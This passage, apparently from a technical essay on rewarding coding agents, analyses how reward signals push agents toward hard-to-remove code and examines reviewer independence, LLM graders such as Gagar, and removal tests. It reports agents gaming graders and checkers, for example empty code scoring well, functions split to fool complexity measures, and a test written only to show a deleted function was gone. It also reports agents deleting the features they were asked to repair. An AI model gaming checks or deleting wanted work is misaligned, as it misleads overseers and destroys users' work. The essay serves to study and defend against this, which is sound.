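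Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 took the lead in November with 49.1%, compared with 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 41.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon. At its highest effort setting, Fable 5.2 cost $44.70 per task and scored lower than at the setting below. OpenAI's models had become cheaper to run on the same test. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol came within half a point of the larger GPT-6.2 Astra for about a fifth of the cost.

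These scores show that models are getting better at meeting maintainers' standards, including unstated ones. They come from using the rubrics to test models, not to train them. A model trained on the rubrics for months might reach 90% by writing better code, or by learning what the rubrics don't check.

### What a verdict at merge time rewards

Suppose that in the twelve-month example the reward is 1 if a reviewer accepts the module and 0 otherwise. If the reviewer accepts both modules, the agent learns nothing from the pair. If the reviewer sometimes notices the tangle and rejects that module, the clean module earns a higher reward on average.

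Nothing after the merge counts, so the verdict cuts the causal diagram's path from removal cost through months in place to reward. Another path remains:

- code written → removal cost → what the reviewer notices → verdict → reward

If reviewers dislike the tangled code they notice, making code harder to remove can only hurt the agent along this path. Any incentive the agent has to influence how hard its code is to remove is therefore an incentive to make removal easier or to make the difficulty less visible, and the reviewers' verdict doesn't show which of these the agent did.

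An agent could end up writing tangled code because it helps with something the reviewer does see. Suppose reviewers accept the clean module 68% of the time. The tangled one has a shorter, tidier-looking set of changes, so they accept it 78% of the time when they miss the tangle and 20% of the time when they notice it. If they notice it with probability d, the tangled module's expected reward is

0.78 × (1 − d) + 0.20 × d = 0.78 − 0.58d

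This is higher than 0.68 whenever d is below about 17%. Training would then make tangled modules more common, although nobody has rewarded the agent for writing code that lasts.

Reviewers are more likely to notice some kinds of tangle than others. A reviewer can see in the changes that the checkout calls the module's internal functions. Shared state is harder to spot, because the reviewer has to know what else reads the variable. A product list that happens to come out in alphabetical order shows no sign of a problem, and most of the sixty callers don't exist yet. A reward for merging would therefore discourage direct calls most and undocumented behaviour least.

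Rewarding an agent for merge decisions removes its incentive to entrench code so that it survives, but creates some incentive to make code look good to reviewers. This is probably an improvement, because the agent no longer gains from writing more tangled code and loses if someone notices the tangle. The remaining problem shrinks as reviewers get better.

### Reviews by people who depend on the code

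A company might prefer to ask for the verdict later, when bugs have had time to surface, but the answer then depends heavily on who gives it. Suppose that at month 7 the company asks the teams that use the pricing module whether to keep it or replace it with the better one. They make the same choice as the project did in the twelve-month example, replacing the clean module and keeping the tangled one. If "keep" counts as a good review, the company is again rewarding code for surviving.

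Asking the checkout team "how good is this module?" helps only partly, because the team may suspect that a bad rating will lead to a replacement and that it will have to do the work. The team may also rely on the module's quirks. If the invoice page needs products in the alphabetical order that the module returns, the module will look correct even when compared with a cleaner one, which will look broken if it returns them in a different order.

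A late review can avoid this if the reviewers have built nothing on the code and judge it as a new submission, using the bug reports from the past six months. But if they treat the module's sixty callers as a sign of quality, the reward will again favor code that is hard to remove.

Maintainers' standards may also shift over time, METR points out, as agents write and review more of the code. If agents' habits come to look normal, whether maintainers merge an agent's code will depend partly on what earlier agents wrote. This resembles the recommender whose posts change what its users like. Training that scores one pull request at a time gives an agent no reason to cause this shift, but the standard its code has to meet could still drift.

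### What makes a reviewer independent

A reviewer whose verdict becomes a reward should satisfy four conditions:

- **No authorship.** People who wrote a tangle know their way around it, so it seems simpler to them than it will to anybody else.
- **No dependence.** People with code built on the module bear the cost of removing it.
- **No knowledge of the author.** Otherwise the verdict may reflect what the reviewer thinks of AI, or of one company's models.
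- **No stake in the score.** A reviewer who gains from high scores, or from low ones, will tend to find reasons for them.

Neither METR's study nor FrontierCode meets all four completely.

| Condition | METR | FrontierCode, as Lu and colleagues describe it |
|---|---|---|
| No authorship | Met for the agents' code | Met; maintainers write the criteria and a reference solution, not the code under test |
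| No dependence | Met; the code went into private copies that nobody used | Met; maintainers fix the criteria in advance |
| No knowledge of the author | Maintainers weren't told, but might have guessed | Tests can't take authorship into account; a model that reads the code might recognise its style |
| No stake | Maintainers earned an hourly wage, plus a bonus if their peers rated the reviews highly | Cognition sells a coding agent of its own |

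METR's bonus is a reasonable way to pay reviewers because it rewards careful reviews rather than acceptances. But it could also encourage reviewers to give the verdict they expect their peers to approve of, which would make their errors less independent.

Blinding reviewers matters less in group training than in a study, because all the attempts in a group come from the same model. A reviewer who marks down AI code by the same amount every time doesn't change how the attempts rank. Blinding matters more when the company compares its agent with a human or with a competitor's agent.

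A reviewer can be independent and still know the project well. The `LOG_WARNING()` criterion came from somebody who knew how the codebase printed its messages, and an outsider might have accepted either version. At merge time, it is easy to find a maintainer who knows the project and doesn't depend on the new code, because nobody has built on it yet. Six months later, the people who know the project best will probably have work that depends on the module. This is a good reason to get the verdict early, even though the reviewer then has less evidence.

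### Language models as reviewers

Maintainers can't review the thousands of attempts that training needs, so a language model would have to give most of the verdicts. FrontierCode already uses one for criteria such as readability, although Lu and colleagues don't name the model. If the same model, or a closely related one, also wrote the code, the reviewer probably doesn't count as independent.

The reviewer might recognise code in its own style and rate it higher. In group training, a flat bonus for code from the reviewer's model family would cancel out, as a flat penalty does. But a bonus that grows with how typical of the family the code looks would push the agent further towards the reviewer's habits with each round of training.

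A reviewing model can also have the same blind spots as the model that wrote the code, even if it shows no favouritism. A model that didn't consider the order of the product list when it wrote the module may not consider it when it reviews the module either. The chance of noticing such a tangle could then be close to zero, in which case the calculation above favours the tangled module. Hiding the author's identity wouldn't help, because the reviewer can miss the tangle without knowing who wrote the module.

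A company can test for favouritism by having two models review their own and each other's code. Suppose model A accepts 60% of its own patches and 50% of B's, while model B accepts 60% of its own and 50% of A's. A's verdicts alone would suggest that A writes better code, but B's verdicts show the reverse. The simplest explanation is that the two write equally good code and each favours its own by ten percentage points. This test can't detect problems that both models miss, so the company also needs human maintainers to review a sample of the same patches, ideally including some in which it has planted tangled code.

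If a model reviewer's verdict affects the reward, the agent will learn to seek its approval, even if the reviewer comes from an unrelated model family. The commentator thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, has the impression that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one user's judgement, not a measurement, but it is the behaviour to expect from an agent trained with such a grader. Human reviewers can be fooled too, but a model reviewer answers in seconds, so the agent gets far more chances during training to learn how to fool it.

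## Gagar: an automated quality grader inside training

Gagar is a method for training coding agents in which a language model reviews the code. After an agent has tried the same task several times, the grading model compares the attempts that passed the tests, and the better-built ones get a larger share of the reward. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which the electronics company Xiaomi used to train its MiMo-V2.6 models. The grader ranks code as soon as the agent delivers it, so the agent gets no reward for code staying in place. But the grader's criteria don't include how hard the code would be to remove.

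### Equal credit for any code that passes

Suppose an agent attempts a task eight times and four attempts pass the tests. To calculate each attempt's advantage, or credit, Dong and colleagues subtract the group's average reward and, like Cursor, don't divide by the standard deviation. Each pass therefore gets 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 and each failure gets −0.5. A passing attempt that fixes the cause of a bug in five lines gets the same +0.5 as one that hides the symptom, loosens a check and rewrites a file it wasn't asked to change.

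Rewarding only the test result can also make code worse over time. Xiaomi's report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes audits that assessed models trained with and without the grader from a maintainer's point of view. Models trained without it increasingly swallowed errors, relaxed validation, added branches for compatibility problems that might never arise, and exported too many functions, making them available to the rest of the program. Other code can come to depend on any exported function, so this makes code harder to remove, even though nobody rewarded the models for how long their code survived. Models trained with the grader tended to write smaller patches that stayed within the request. Xiaomi gives no numbers for these audits.

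### How the grader ranks attempts

The grader is an agent that works in a shared workspace containing the task, the codebase, and every attempt's patch, test output and full record of steps. It starts from a summary of each attempt, reads the parts that need a closer look, and runs its own checks when reading doesn't settle a question. It uses failed attempts to see which requirements are easy to miss, but ranks only passing attempts. It must support any criticism with evidence, such as a line in the patch or the result of a check.

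If the grader confirms that an attempt relied on a leaked answer, that attempt's reward drops to zero. The grader scores the remaining passing attempts from 1 to 5 on five criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Signs of good code | Signs of poor code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | 30% | Fixes the root cause | Works around the symptom |
| Precision | 25% | Changes the right places and covers the whole behaviour | Scattered special cases |
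| Minimality | 20% | Makes only the edits the task needs | Unrelated refactoring, redundant helper functions |
| Side effects | 15% | Leaves surrounding behaviour and public interfaces alone | New risks in core code |
| Consistency | 10% | Reuses the codebase's existing abstractions | Ad hoc mechanisms |

The weighted scores give a starting order, which the grader can revise if it has evidence. Ties are allowed. Each attempt then gets a quality factor, f. In the runs with the smaller model, MiMo-V2.6-Flash, an attempt enters the top tier only if it scores at least 4 on every criterion and has no serious unresolved problem. The best attempts in that tier get f = 1, and the others get 0.9. Middle-tier attempts get between 0.4 and 0.85. Attempts with major defects, such as a rewrite nobody requested, get 0.2.

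Ranking attempts side by side seems to give steadier results than scoring them one at a time. In *Prioritizing the Best* (2026), a judge graded the same answers four times on reasoning problems that combine text and images. The variance of the rewards was 0.026 when the judge scored each answer alone and 0.016 when it ranked the correct answers together.

A consistent grader can still be wrong. Qwen tested four models as grading agents, asking each to choose the best of up to four complete programs. The strongest grader agreed with the programs' tests 70.4% of the time and the weakest 54.5%. Qwen also found that some graders fixed bugs in the code before grading it. Dong and colleagues say their grader has good accuracy but don't give a figure.

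Xiaomi first used Claude Opus 5 as the grader, which took about 2,000 seconds per group. It then switched to a version of MiMo-V2.6-Pro, the larger of the two models, saved before its reinforcement learning began. This cut the time to about 600 seconds. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for Pro, including about $330,000 (12.7%) on grading.

### Moving credit between passing attempts

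Gagar gives each passing attempt a credit of

A* = (1 − R̄) · f / f̄

where R̄ is the share of attempts that pass and f̄ is the average quality factor among the passes. Failed attempts keep their credit of −R̄.

Suppose two of the four passes in the group of eight get f = 1 and the other two get f = 0.5. The average factor is 0.75, so the first two get 0.5 × 1 / 0.75 = 0.667 credit each and the other two get 0.333 each. The four credits still add up to 2, as they did when each was 0.5. A passing attempt gains credit if its factor is above the average for the passes and loses credit if it is below.

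Because the comparison is relative, a flaw that every passing attempt shares is not penalized. If all four pricing modules save orders in a private format, they get equal factors and each keeps its 0.5. However, the training software caps the rescaling, 1/f̄, at 1.5, which lowers the result when the passing attempts are poor overall. If all four were in the bottom tier, each would get 0.325. The agent would then learn less from them but would still learn to write more code like them.

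Gagar gives every passing attempt some positive credit, however badly it ranks. A simpler design would use f itself as the reward and subtract the group's average. Suppose seven of eight attempts pass, six with f = 1 and one with f = 0.5. The simpler design gives the poor pass −0.31, which discourages it, while Gagar gives it +0.07. *From Absolute to Relative* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2026) treats negative credit for a correct answer as a mistake and limits it, which makes sense for the mathematics and logic problems it covers. For code that other people have to maintain, the designer might want to give a passing but badly tangled module some negative credit.

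The credit that depends on quality also shrinks as the agent improves. When half the attempts pass, an attempt with f = 1 gets 0.333 more than one with f = 0.5. If 14 of 16 pass and the factors split the same way, the difference is 0.083. If all 16 pass, Gagar discards the group, so it doesn't reward quality on tasks where the tests no longer distinguish between attempts.

Xiaomi partly fills this gap with another method for some of the tasks that the model usually passes. An agent studies several attempts at each task in advance and writes criteria for it. During training, a grader scores each new attempt's code and working methods, and the reward is the product of the two scores and the test result. Attempts that all pass the tests can therefore earn different rewards.

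### Lowering credit without restoring the total

If Gagar only multiplied each pass's credit by its factor, the passes in the group of eight would get 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. They would total 1.5, while the failures would still total −2. Training would then push the model away from failed attempts more strongly than towards successful ones. Making one output less likely makes others more likely, including ones that may not be good, so an excess of negative credit can make the model's behaviour more random.

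Dong and colleagues trained Flash this way for comparison. Over 30 training steps, its entropy, a measure of how random the model's choices are, rose from 0.359 to 0.905, compared with 0.358 to 0.513 with the total restored. The average attempt grew from 47,100 to 114,100 tokens, compared with 46,500 to 69,900 under Gagar. The pass rate on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software development tasks, fell from 56.5% at step 18 to 48.8% at step 20, then recovered to 56.2% at step 28. By then, the model trained with Gagar was at 62.2%.

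Dong and colleagues warn against blaming this instability on quality-based rewards in general. The simpler design, which subtracts the average after applying the factors, also balances positive and negative credit. They don't report a run with it, so it isn't clear that Gagar's way of restoring the total is better.

### Gagar against test results alone

In the main experiment, Dong and colleagues trained Flash on coding tasks twice from the same starting point, once with Gagar and once with a reward based only on the tests. They stopped the tests-only run at step 28 because its performance was falling quickly.

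| At step 28 | Tests only | Gagar |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE: pass rate | 50.2% | 62.2% |
| DeepSWE: turns per attempt | 132.3 | 111.6 |
| DeepSWE: tokens per attempt | 191,900 | 172,900 |
| SWE-bench Pro: turns per attempt | 58.4 | 54.6 |
| SWE-bench Pro: tokens per attempt | 79,900 | 68,600 |

The 12-point gap on DeepSWE reflects a difference in stability more than in peak performance. The tests-only run scored 58.5% at step 20, before its attempts grew so long that more of them hit the length limit. Gagar's best score, 63.4% at step 44, is 4.9 points higher. On SWE-bench Pro, the tests-only run stayed at about 59% from step 16 on, while Gagar reached 62.5% at step 52.

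The experiment also can't show how much of the gain came from judging quality correctly. Besides ranking the code, the grader removed the reward for leaked answers, which could have helped by itself. A run with random rankings would be a useful check, but Dong and colleagues report none.

A direct comparison of code quality used Claude Opus 5 to review attempts at 30 DeepSWE tasks, with the training method hidden. At the last checkpoint that both runs reached, code from the Gagar run averaged 4.03 out of 5, compared with 3.70 for the tests-only run. Among attempts that passed, those from the Gagar run had an average win rate of 69.8%. The clearest improvements were in precision, minimality and side effects.

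The win rate is more useful than the averages, which include failed attempts, because the tests-only model failed more often. But the comparison was made when that model was at its worst. Opus 5 also used the same five criteria as the training grader, so the result shows that Gagar improved what it rewarded, according to a judge from another company, but not that the code was easier to maintain in other ways. Such narrow measurement is common. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve generated code and found that only 70 measured any aspect of quality besides the one they targeted.

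Xiaomi also used Gagar in much larger runs that mixed coding with other tasks. The resulting models scored 67.9% (Flash) and 71.9% (Pro) on DeepSWE. There were no matching runs without Gagar, so these results show that the method works at scale but not how much it contributed. *MiMo-V2.6* lists the same two scores for the models after a further stage of training, in which each learned from several specialised teacher models.

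### What the ranking does to entrenchment

Gagar removes the incentive a survival reward creates to write code that is hard to replace, because the agent receives its credit before anyone could have replaced the code. Each attempt is compared with the other attempts at the task, which all start from the same codebase, so an agent can't raise its credit by making its own code hard to replace. It could do so if the baseline were taken at month 6.

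The criteria also discourage some kinds of entanglement. An agent that edits sixty files so they call its module's internal functions will probably lose points for minimality and side effects. But the minimality criterion can also favour a tangled module, and so can FrontierCode's limit on code growth.

Suppose two of four attempts at the pricing module pass, one clean and one tangled. The clean module has a single entry point, which only one other file uses so far, and the grader takes it for a redundant helper. It gives the module 3 for minimality and 5 for everything else, a weighted score of 4.6. In the tangled attempt, the checkout reads the module's internal variable directly, which takes fewer lines. The grader gives that attempt 4 for side effects, 4 for consistency and 5 for the rest, a weighted score of 4.75. Because the clean module scored 3 for minimality, it misses the top tier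 and gets f = 0.85 and a credit of 0.46. The tangled module gets f = 1 and a credit of 0.54.

If the grader lowers the side-effects score to 2 because of the risk from the shared variable, the order reverses, with the clean module getting 0.65 and the tangled one 0.32. The agent's incentive therefore depends on whether the grader predicts the problem, which is harder because criticism needs evidence. The grader can cite sixty edited files, but it can't easily cite the invoice page that will later rely on alphabetical order. It also receives no information about what happened later, so it can't identify which of its rankings were mistaken.

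The consistency criterion could also add to existing tangled dependencies. If the rest of the shop's code calls the old pricing module's internal functions, an attempt that does the same will look more consistent and more minimal than one that adds a proper entry point. The extra caller makes the old module a little harder to replace, even though the agent gains nothing from it later.

The grader isn't independent of the agent either. An earlier version of Pro grades Pro's code, and an earlier version of Flash's larger sibling grades Flash's code, so the agent and grader may miss the same problems.

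### Whether agents learn to game the grader

Dong and colleagues check whether agents use leaked answers, but not whether agents learn to write code that the grader overrates. Xiaomi reports that confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts throughout its large runs. That figure covers only cheating that the grader and Xiaomi's other checks could confirm, so it wouldn't include code that fooled the grader.

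Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained models to answer medical and science questions, with one model grading the answers against a list of criteria. As training went on, three stronger models from different companies also graded the answers. Of the criteria that a weak training grader newly marked as met on medical questions, the share that all three outside graders rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With a strong training grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

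Watching the trend matters because graders can differ for harmless reasons. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a judge that is always too generous shifts its scores by a constant amount, which can't make them rise while a better judge's scores fall. Gagar would need its grader's raw scores for this test. Its formula fixes the total credit for a given pass rate, so an agent that learned to impress the grader would not raise the average reward.

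Opus 5's review is some evidence against gaming, because a different model also preferred Gagar's code. But a second judge with the same criteria can't detect harm that the criteria leave out. In the medical run with the strong grader, Mahmoud and colleagues found that outside judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the criteria, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they had no list of criteria. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. Gagar's criteria similarly leave out how hard code is to remove, so code could become harder to remove during training while both the grader and Opus 5 rated it as better.

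## Bonuses for modular and easily removed code

A designer who wants to discourage entrenchment could give the agent a bonus for code that is easy to remove. This reverses the incentive of a survival reward, because each needless caller or private data format reduces the bonus. Ease of removal is hard to measure, however. Automatic checks of a program's structure take little compute, and researchers have already trained models on them. Having another agent try to remove the code takes more compute but comes closer to what a maintainer has to do.

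### Hiding the decisions that are likely to change

Code is modular if people can change or replace one part of it without changing the rest. *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) gave the classic rule for choosing the parts. Its example is a small indexing program that reads lines of text, makes every "circular shift" of each line by moving words one at a time from the front to the end, and prints all the shifts in alphabetical order.

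Most programmers would make each processing step a module: reading, shifting, alphabetizing and printing. These modules all work on the same tables in memory, so each depends on how the tables store characters. Parnas proposed giving each module one design decision to hide from the others. In his design, only the line-storage module depends on how text is stored, and the other modules get characters by calling its functions. He compared the two designs on five decisions that were likely to change.

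| Decision that changes | Modules affected, if each is a processing step | Modules affected, if each hides a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the input | Input | Input |
| Keeping every line in memory | All | Line storage |
| Packing four characters into one unit of memory | All | Line storage |
| Keeping an index of the shifts instead of the shifts themselves | Shifter, alphabetizer, output | Shifter |
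| Sorting the whole list in advance | Alphabetizer, output | Alphabetizer |

Parnas points out that both designs could produce an identical finished program, so no test of its behaviour would reveal which one the author had used. He also found a mistake in his own design. The shifter's interface specified an order for the shifts that the other modules didn't need, which ruled out a version that produced them alphabetically from the start. The alphabetical product list in the online shop's pricing module has a similar flaw, except that nobody documented the order.

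Programmers use the term coupling for how strongly modules depend on one another, and cohesion for how well the contents of a single module belong together. The tangled pricing module has high coupling because sixty places call its internal functions. If it also sent the shop's newsletters, it would have low cohesion.

MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak measured coupling as the potential for a change in one component to spread to others. They compared pairs of similar products, one from a tightly knit organization and one from a looser community, and found that coupling differed by up to a factor of eight. Developers therefore have a lot of choice in how tightly to couple a program that does a given job. Lagerström, MacCormack and colleagues (2019), in *A Methodology for Operationalizing Enterprise IT Architecture*, found that tightly coupled applications cost significantly more to change. In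 one commercial product with six major releases, tightly coupled components were also more likely to survive into later versions, which is consistent with the case against rewarding code for surviving.

### Modules as options

In *The Option Value of Modularity in Design*, Clark and Baldwin (2002) use the financial concept of an option to explain why a project should care about removal before it plans to remove anything. An option is a right to do something later without an obligation to do so. A modular design gives its owner the option to replace an early, inferior version of one part with a better one without changing the others. The value of this option depends on how much better the replacements might be, how much it costs to try them, and how visible the module is to the rest of the system.

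The twelve-month example already contains such an option. If a module yields y points a month and costs r to remove, the project's value for the year is

12y + max(0, 6 × (14 − y) − r)

The term 12y is what the module yields if it stays all year. The other term is the gain from switching at month 7, or zero if switching isn't worth it. The total is 120 + 12 = 132 for the clean module and 108 + 0 = 108 for the tangled one.

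Uncertainty makes the option more valuable. Suppose the better module is equally likely to yield 10 or 18 points a month, instead of yielding 14 for certain. The project would replace the clean module only if the new one yielded 18, and the option would be worth 18 points on average instead of 12. The tangled module's option would still be worth nothing, because even an 18-point successor would add 54 points, less than the 60-point removal cost. A bonus for low removal cost rewards the agent for leaving the project this option.

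### Training on a code-quality score

Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, tested whether a model would write better code if its reward included an automatic quality score. Their program runs a set of checkers over Python code, looking for problems with maintainability, security, reliability and performance. Each problem has a weight, from 0.5 for a minor remark to 10 for a critical fault. If the weights add up to W, the quality score is

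1 / (1 + W)

Code with no problems scores 1. A single low-severity problem, with a weight of 1, halves the score, and a single critical one reduces it to 0.09. The quality score made up 50% of the reward, the share of tests passed 30%, and correct formatting 20%. The control models had the same training without the quality score.

Robeyns and Aitchison trained three small models on 200 programming problems that another language model had written. The table shows the results on problems held back from training.

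| Model | Quality, control | Quality, with the score in the reward | Tests passed, control | Tests passed, with the score in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.766 | 0.878 | 56.7% | 69.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 | 0.894 | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791 | 0.864 | 30.5% | 21.7% |

The human evaluation is more important than the rise in the score, which isn't surprising because the training rewarded it. In blind comparisons of solutions from the two Qwen models, expert annotators preferred the model trained for quality in 78.6% of 159 pairs. In a published example, the preferred kind of code has no unused import, states the types of its inputs and handles an empty list first.

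These improvements are real, but they have little to do with how easy the code is to remove. The checkers flag overly complex functions, unused code, files of more than 1,000 lines and functions with too many inputs. None counts how many other files depend on the code, and the problems were too small for other files to matter. CodeThread also found that such structural measures mostly fail to predict which code will cause trouble in the next task.

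The formula can also score an empty answer above a working one. An empty but correctly formatted answer with no reported problems would get 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7, while a solution that passes every test but has two low-severity problems would get 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.17 = 0.67. Robeyns and Aitchison don't report that any model learned to exploit this, and two of the three models passed more tests than their controls. OLMo's lower pass rate could reflect the same trade-off, or a very small model may just have struggled to learn two things at once.

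### Empty code and tiny functions

In *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) began with a reward of 1 if their checker found no problems and 0 otherwise. In early experiments, the model learned to write nothing or only comments. The researchers then averaged the quality reward with the share of tests passed and gave −1 to any program that didn't run.

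Averaging the two rewards could still give 0.5 to a function that runs and has all the right type labels but always returns nothing, the same as a correct program with one missing label. Multiplying the rewards would give zero to anything that fails the tests completely, but also to every working program with a single flaw.

Kadam's October 2026 review also found that, across the field, rewards for quality alone lead to empty, trivial or very short code, and that the reinforcement learning methods that avoid this combine quality with correctness. Kadam warns that rewarding correctness still leaves loopholes, because a program that recognizes the test inputs and prints stored answers passes the tests but is impossible to maintain.

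Kadam also retested a combined reward on two of Google's open Gemma 4 models, rewarding them for code that passed the tests and had no problems reported by the checkers. Compared with a single answer from the original model, this training lowered the number of maintainability problems per thousand lines by about 14 for one model and 15 for the other. A much simpler way to use the same checkers is to draw four answers from the original model and, among those that pass the example tests, keep the one with the fewest serious problems. Compared with this method, training did better only on the checkers' own counts. Most differences in complexity and in the ratings of two model judges were within the margin of error.

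Kadam rated 440 pieces of code for readability and maintainability before looking at any automatic score, and the ratings were lower where the checkers reported more problems (a correlation of −0.81). But a model can lower the number of reported problems in ways that don't help a reader. When models revised their code using the checkers' reports, more than 60% of the maintainability problems disappeared, yet a model judge rated the code lower for all four models tested. In a user study that Kadam cites, reviewers rejected 55% of revisions that had passed a popular security checker.

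Jackson and colleagues at Cursor give the example that a model can learn to split code into artificially small functions to game a complexity measure. Suppose the shop's discount calculation is one function with 20 paths through it, and the checker flags any function with more than ten. The agent can cut it into four functions with about five paths each, which pass the same eight variables back and forth. The checker no longer flags the code, but a programmer who wants to change a discount has to follow the calculation through four functions. In Parnas's terms, none of the four hides a decision from the others.

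### Asking another agent to take the code out

A removal test measures how hard a module is to remove by having a second agent, the remover, replace it with a reference module, as in the replacement task proposed alongside CodeThread. The training program then gives the module's author a graded penalty rather than a pass or a fail, based on the files the remover had to edit outside the module, the tests that still fail at the end, and the effort involved.

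With made-up prices, the two modules from the twelve-month example could get their removal costs as follows.

| | Price | Clean module | Tangled module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other files edited | 0.5 points each | 4 files: 2 | 60 files: 30 |
| Tests still failing | 1 point each | 0 tests: 0 | 5 tests: 5 |
| Remover's working time | 5 points an hour | 2 hours: 10 | 5 hours: 25 |
| **Removal cost** | | **12** | **60** |

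The author can lower each of these numbers without making the module any easier to replace. Putting unrelated code into one very large file reduces the number of files to edit, and writing fewer tests reduces the number that can fail. The author could also add comments that tell the remover which callers are safe to delete, which would help if they were true but mislead the remover if they were false. Basing the penalty on several measures at once helps, because a very large file should at least take the remover longer to work through. The designer can also write the tests instead of leaving them to the author.

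Untested dependencies, such as the invoice page's reliance on alphabetical order, are a harder problem. The remover won't edit the invoice page, no test will fail, and the author won't be penalized. A careless remover would make the tangled module look easy to remove. As in the replacement task, other agents would also have to build on the module before the remover starts.

### Whether current agents can do the removing

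Agents are already good at removing small pieces of code if they know exactly what to remove. *Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chandratre and Datar, 2026) describes a system that removes old feature flags at the delivery company DoorDash. A feature flag is a switch in the code that turns a feature on or off without a new release. Once everybody has the feature, the switch and the code for the "off" case serve no purpose.

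Of the 50 most recent removals, engineers accepted 31 unchanged and 14 after small revisions. In the other five, the agent removed most of the dead code but missed one or two links in a long chain of function calls, and an engineer had to finish the removal. Chandratre and Datar observed no bugs from the changes. An average removal took 13.8 minutes and cost $4.79.

Harder removals also generally took longer, with simple flags averaging 7.5 minutes and complex ones 17.7. This is encouraging for a removal test, although Chandratre and Datar sorted the flags by complexity after the removals, and an engineer had confirmed before each removal which value the code should keep.

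Agents do much worse when they have to find the unwanted code themselves. In *RepoClean*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built 200 tasks from 34 popular Python projects. For each task, they took code that the developers had deleted and put it back into a recent version of the project, where it made some tests fail. The agent had to remove the old code, which averaged 257 lines across 16 files, and keep everything else working.

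| Model | Tasks solved | Old code removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.0% | 76.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21.5% | 71.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 17.5% | 70.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.5% | 70.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 13.5% | 65.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9.5% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 1.0% | 14.3% |

A task counts as solved only if every test passes, so most failures were partial. The agents typically removed most of the old code but missed some, or removed something the project still needed. On tasks where some tests passed at the start, about 15% of runs broke at least one of those tests. In one case, Kimi K3 deleted a function that the current version still used, then wrote a test that checked only that the function was gone.

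RepoClean is harder than a removal test would be, because the remover in a removal test knows which module to remove. On a smaller set of 40 tasks, Yuan and colleagues told three of the models which files contained old code. GPT-6.1 Sol's success rate rose from 15% to 27.5%, but the other two changed by only 2.5 points, one up and one down. Knowing where to look is evidently only part of the job. The rest is working out what else depends on the code, which is what a removal test is supposed to measure.

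Current agents are too unreliable at removing modules that have spread through a project for a single attempt to set the author's reward. If the remover breaks the checkout, it's hard to tell whether the author or the remover was at fault. Counting the remover's steps has the same problem, because the count depends heavily on which agent does the removing. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash averaged 293 steps per task and GPT-6 Astra averaged 34, with nearly the same success rate.

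Using the same remover for every attempt in a training group controls for that difference, and averaging over several runs reduces the noise. GPT-6 Astra also solved fewer tasks as the old code grew longer and spread over more files, which suggests that its failure rate is related to how hard the code is to remove. But with eight attempts per group, three removals of each, and DoorDash's average cost, the removals alone would cost about $115 per training task.

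### Deleting the feature with the fault

A remover that is rewarded for deleting code may delete too much. Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, came across this while studying repairs. She planted defects in 25 pull requests that each added a small feature to an open-source project. The defects broke the project's own rules, such as a ban on one layer of the program using another. Three Claude models had to review the changes and fix any problems, with five runs per model on each pull request.

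The agent often removed the defect by deleting the file that contained it, which also removed the new feature. Claude Fable 5.1, the largest of the three models, did this in 44 of 125 runs. Its success rate would have been 80% if every run that removed the defect had counted as a success, but it repaired the code and kept the feature in 45% of runs.

Wynter then gave the agents reports from a commercial checker, which located each defect and flagged any deletion of a file that the pull request had added. The table shows how many of the 125 runs still ended with the feature removed.

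| Model | No reports | Reports on defects only | Reports on defects and deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 19 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 31 | 29 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44 | 17 | 0 |

Wynter's company makes the checker, but the last two columns differ only in the deletion check, so comparing them doesn't depend on the quality of the checker's other reports. The deletion check looks only for deleted or emptied files. Across the whole study, 21 apparent repairs in Python kept the file but deleted the behaviour inside it. In these cases the new feature validated incoming data, and the agent satisfied the layering rule by removing the validation.

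Nobody had trained these agents to delete features, and a reward for removal could make the habit stronger. To pass a removal test, the project must therefore still do everything it did before, as checked by tests that the remover can't edit. The remover also shouldn't learn from the same reward as the author. If both are rewarded when the removal looks easy, the author benefits from a remover that quietly drops the hard cases.

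The agent writing the code has a similar shortcut, because a module that does very little is easy to remove. Empty code gets a perfect score from many quality checkers, and it would also pass a removal test without any effort.

### The bonus in the twelve-month example

Suppose the agent's reward for the pricing module is

three months of value + w × (60 − removal cost)

The designer chooses w, the penalty for each point of removal cost. The constant 60 only sets the tangled module's bonus to zero, and it cancels out in group training. Because the window is short, the agent gains nothing by keeping its module in place after month 3.

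The agent could also choose a thin duplicate, a single file that copies a few discount rules from elsewhere in the shop, handles only the common cases, and contains nothing that other modules could call. It yields 7 points a month. Removing it takes 2 points, because the project only has to delete the file and change one line in the checkout. The table also includes an empty module, which does nothing.

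| | Clean | Tangled | Thin duplicate | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value per month | 10 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
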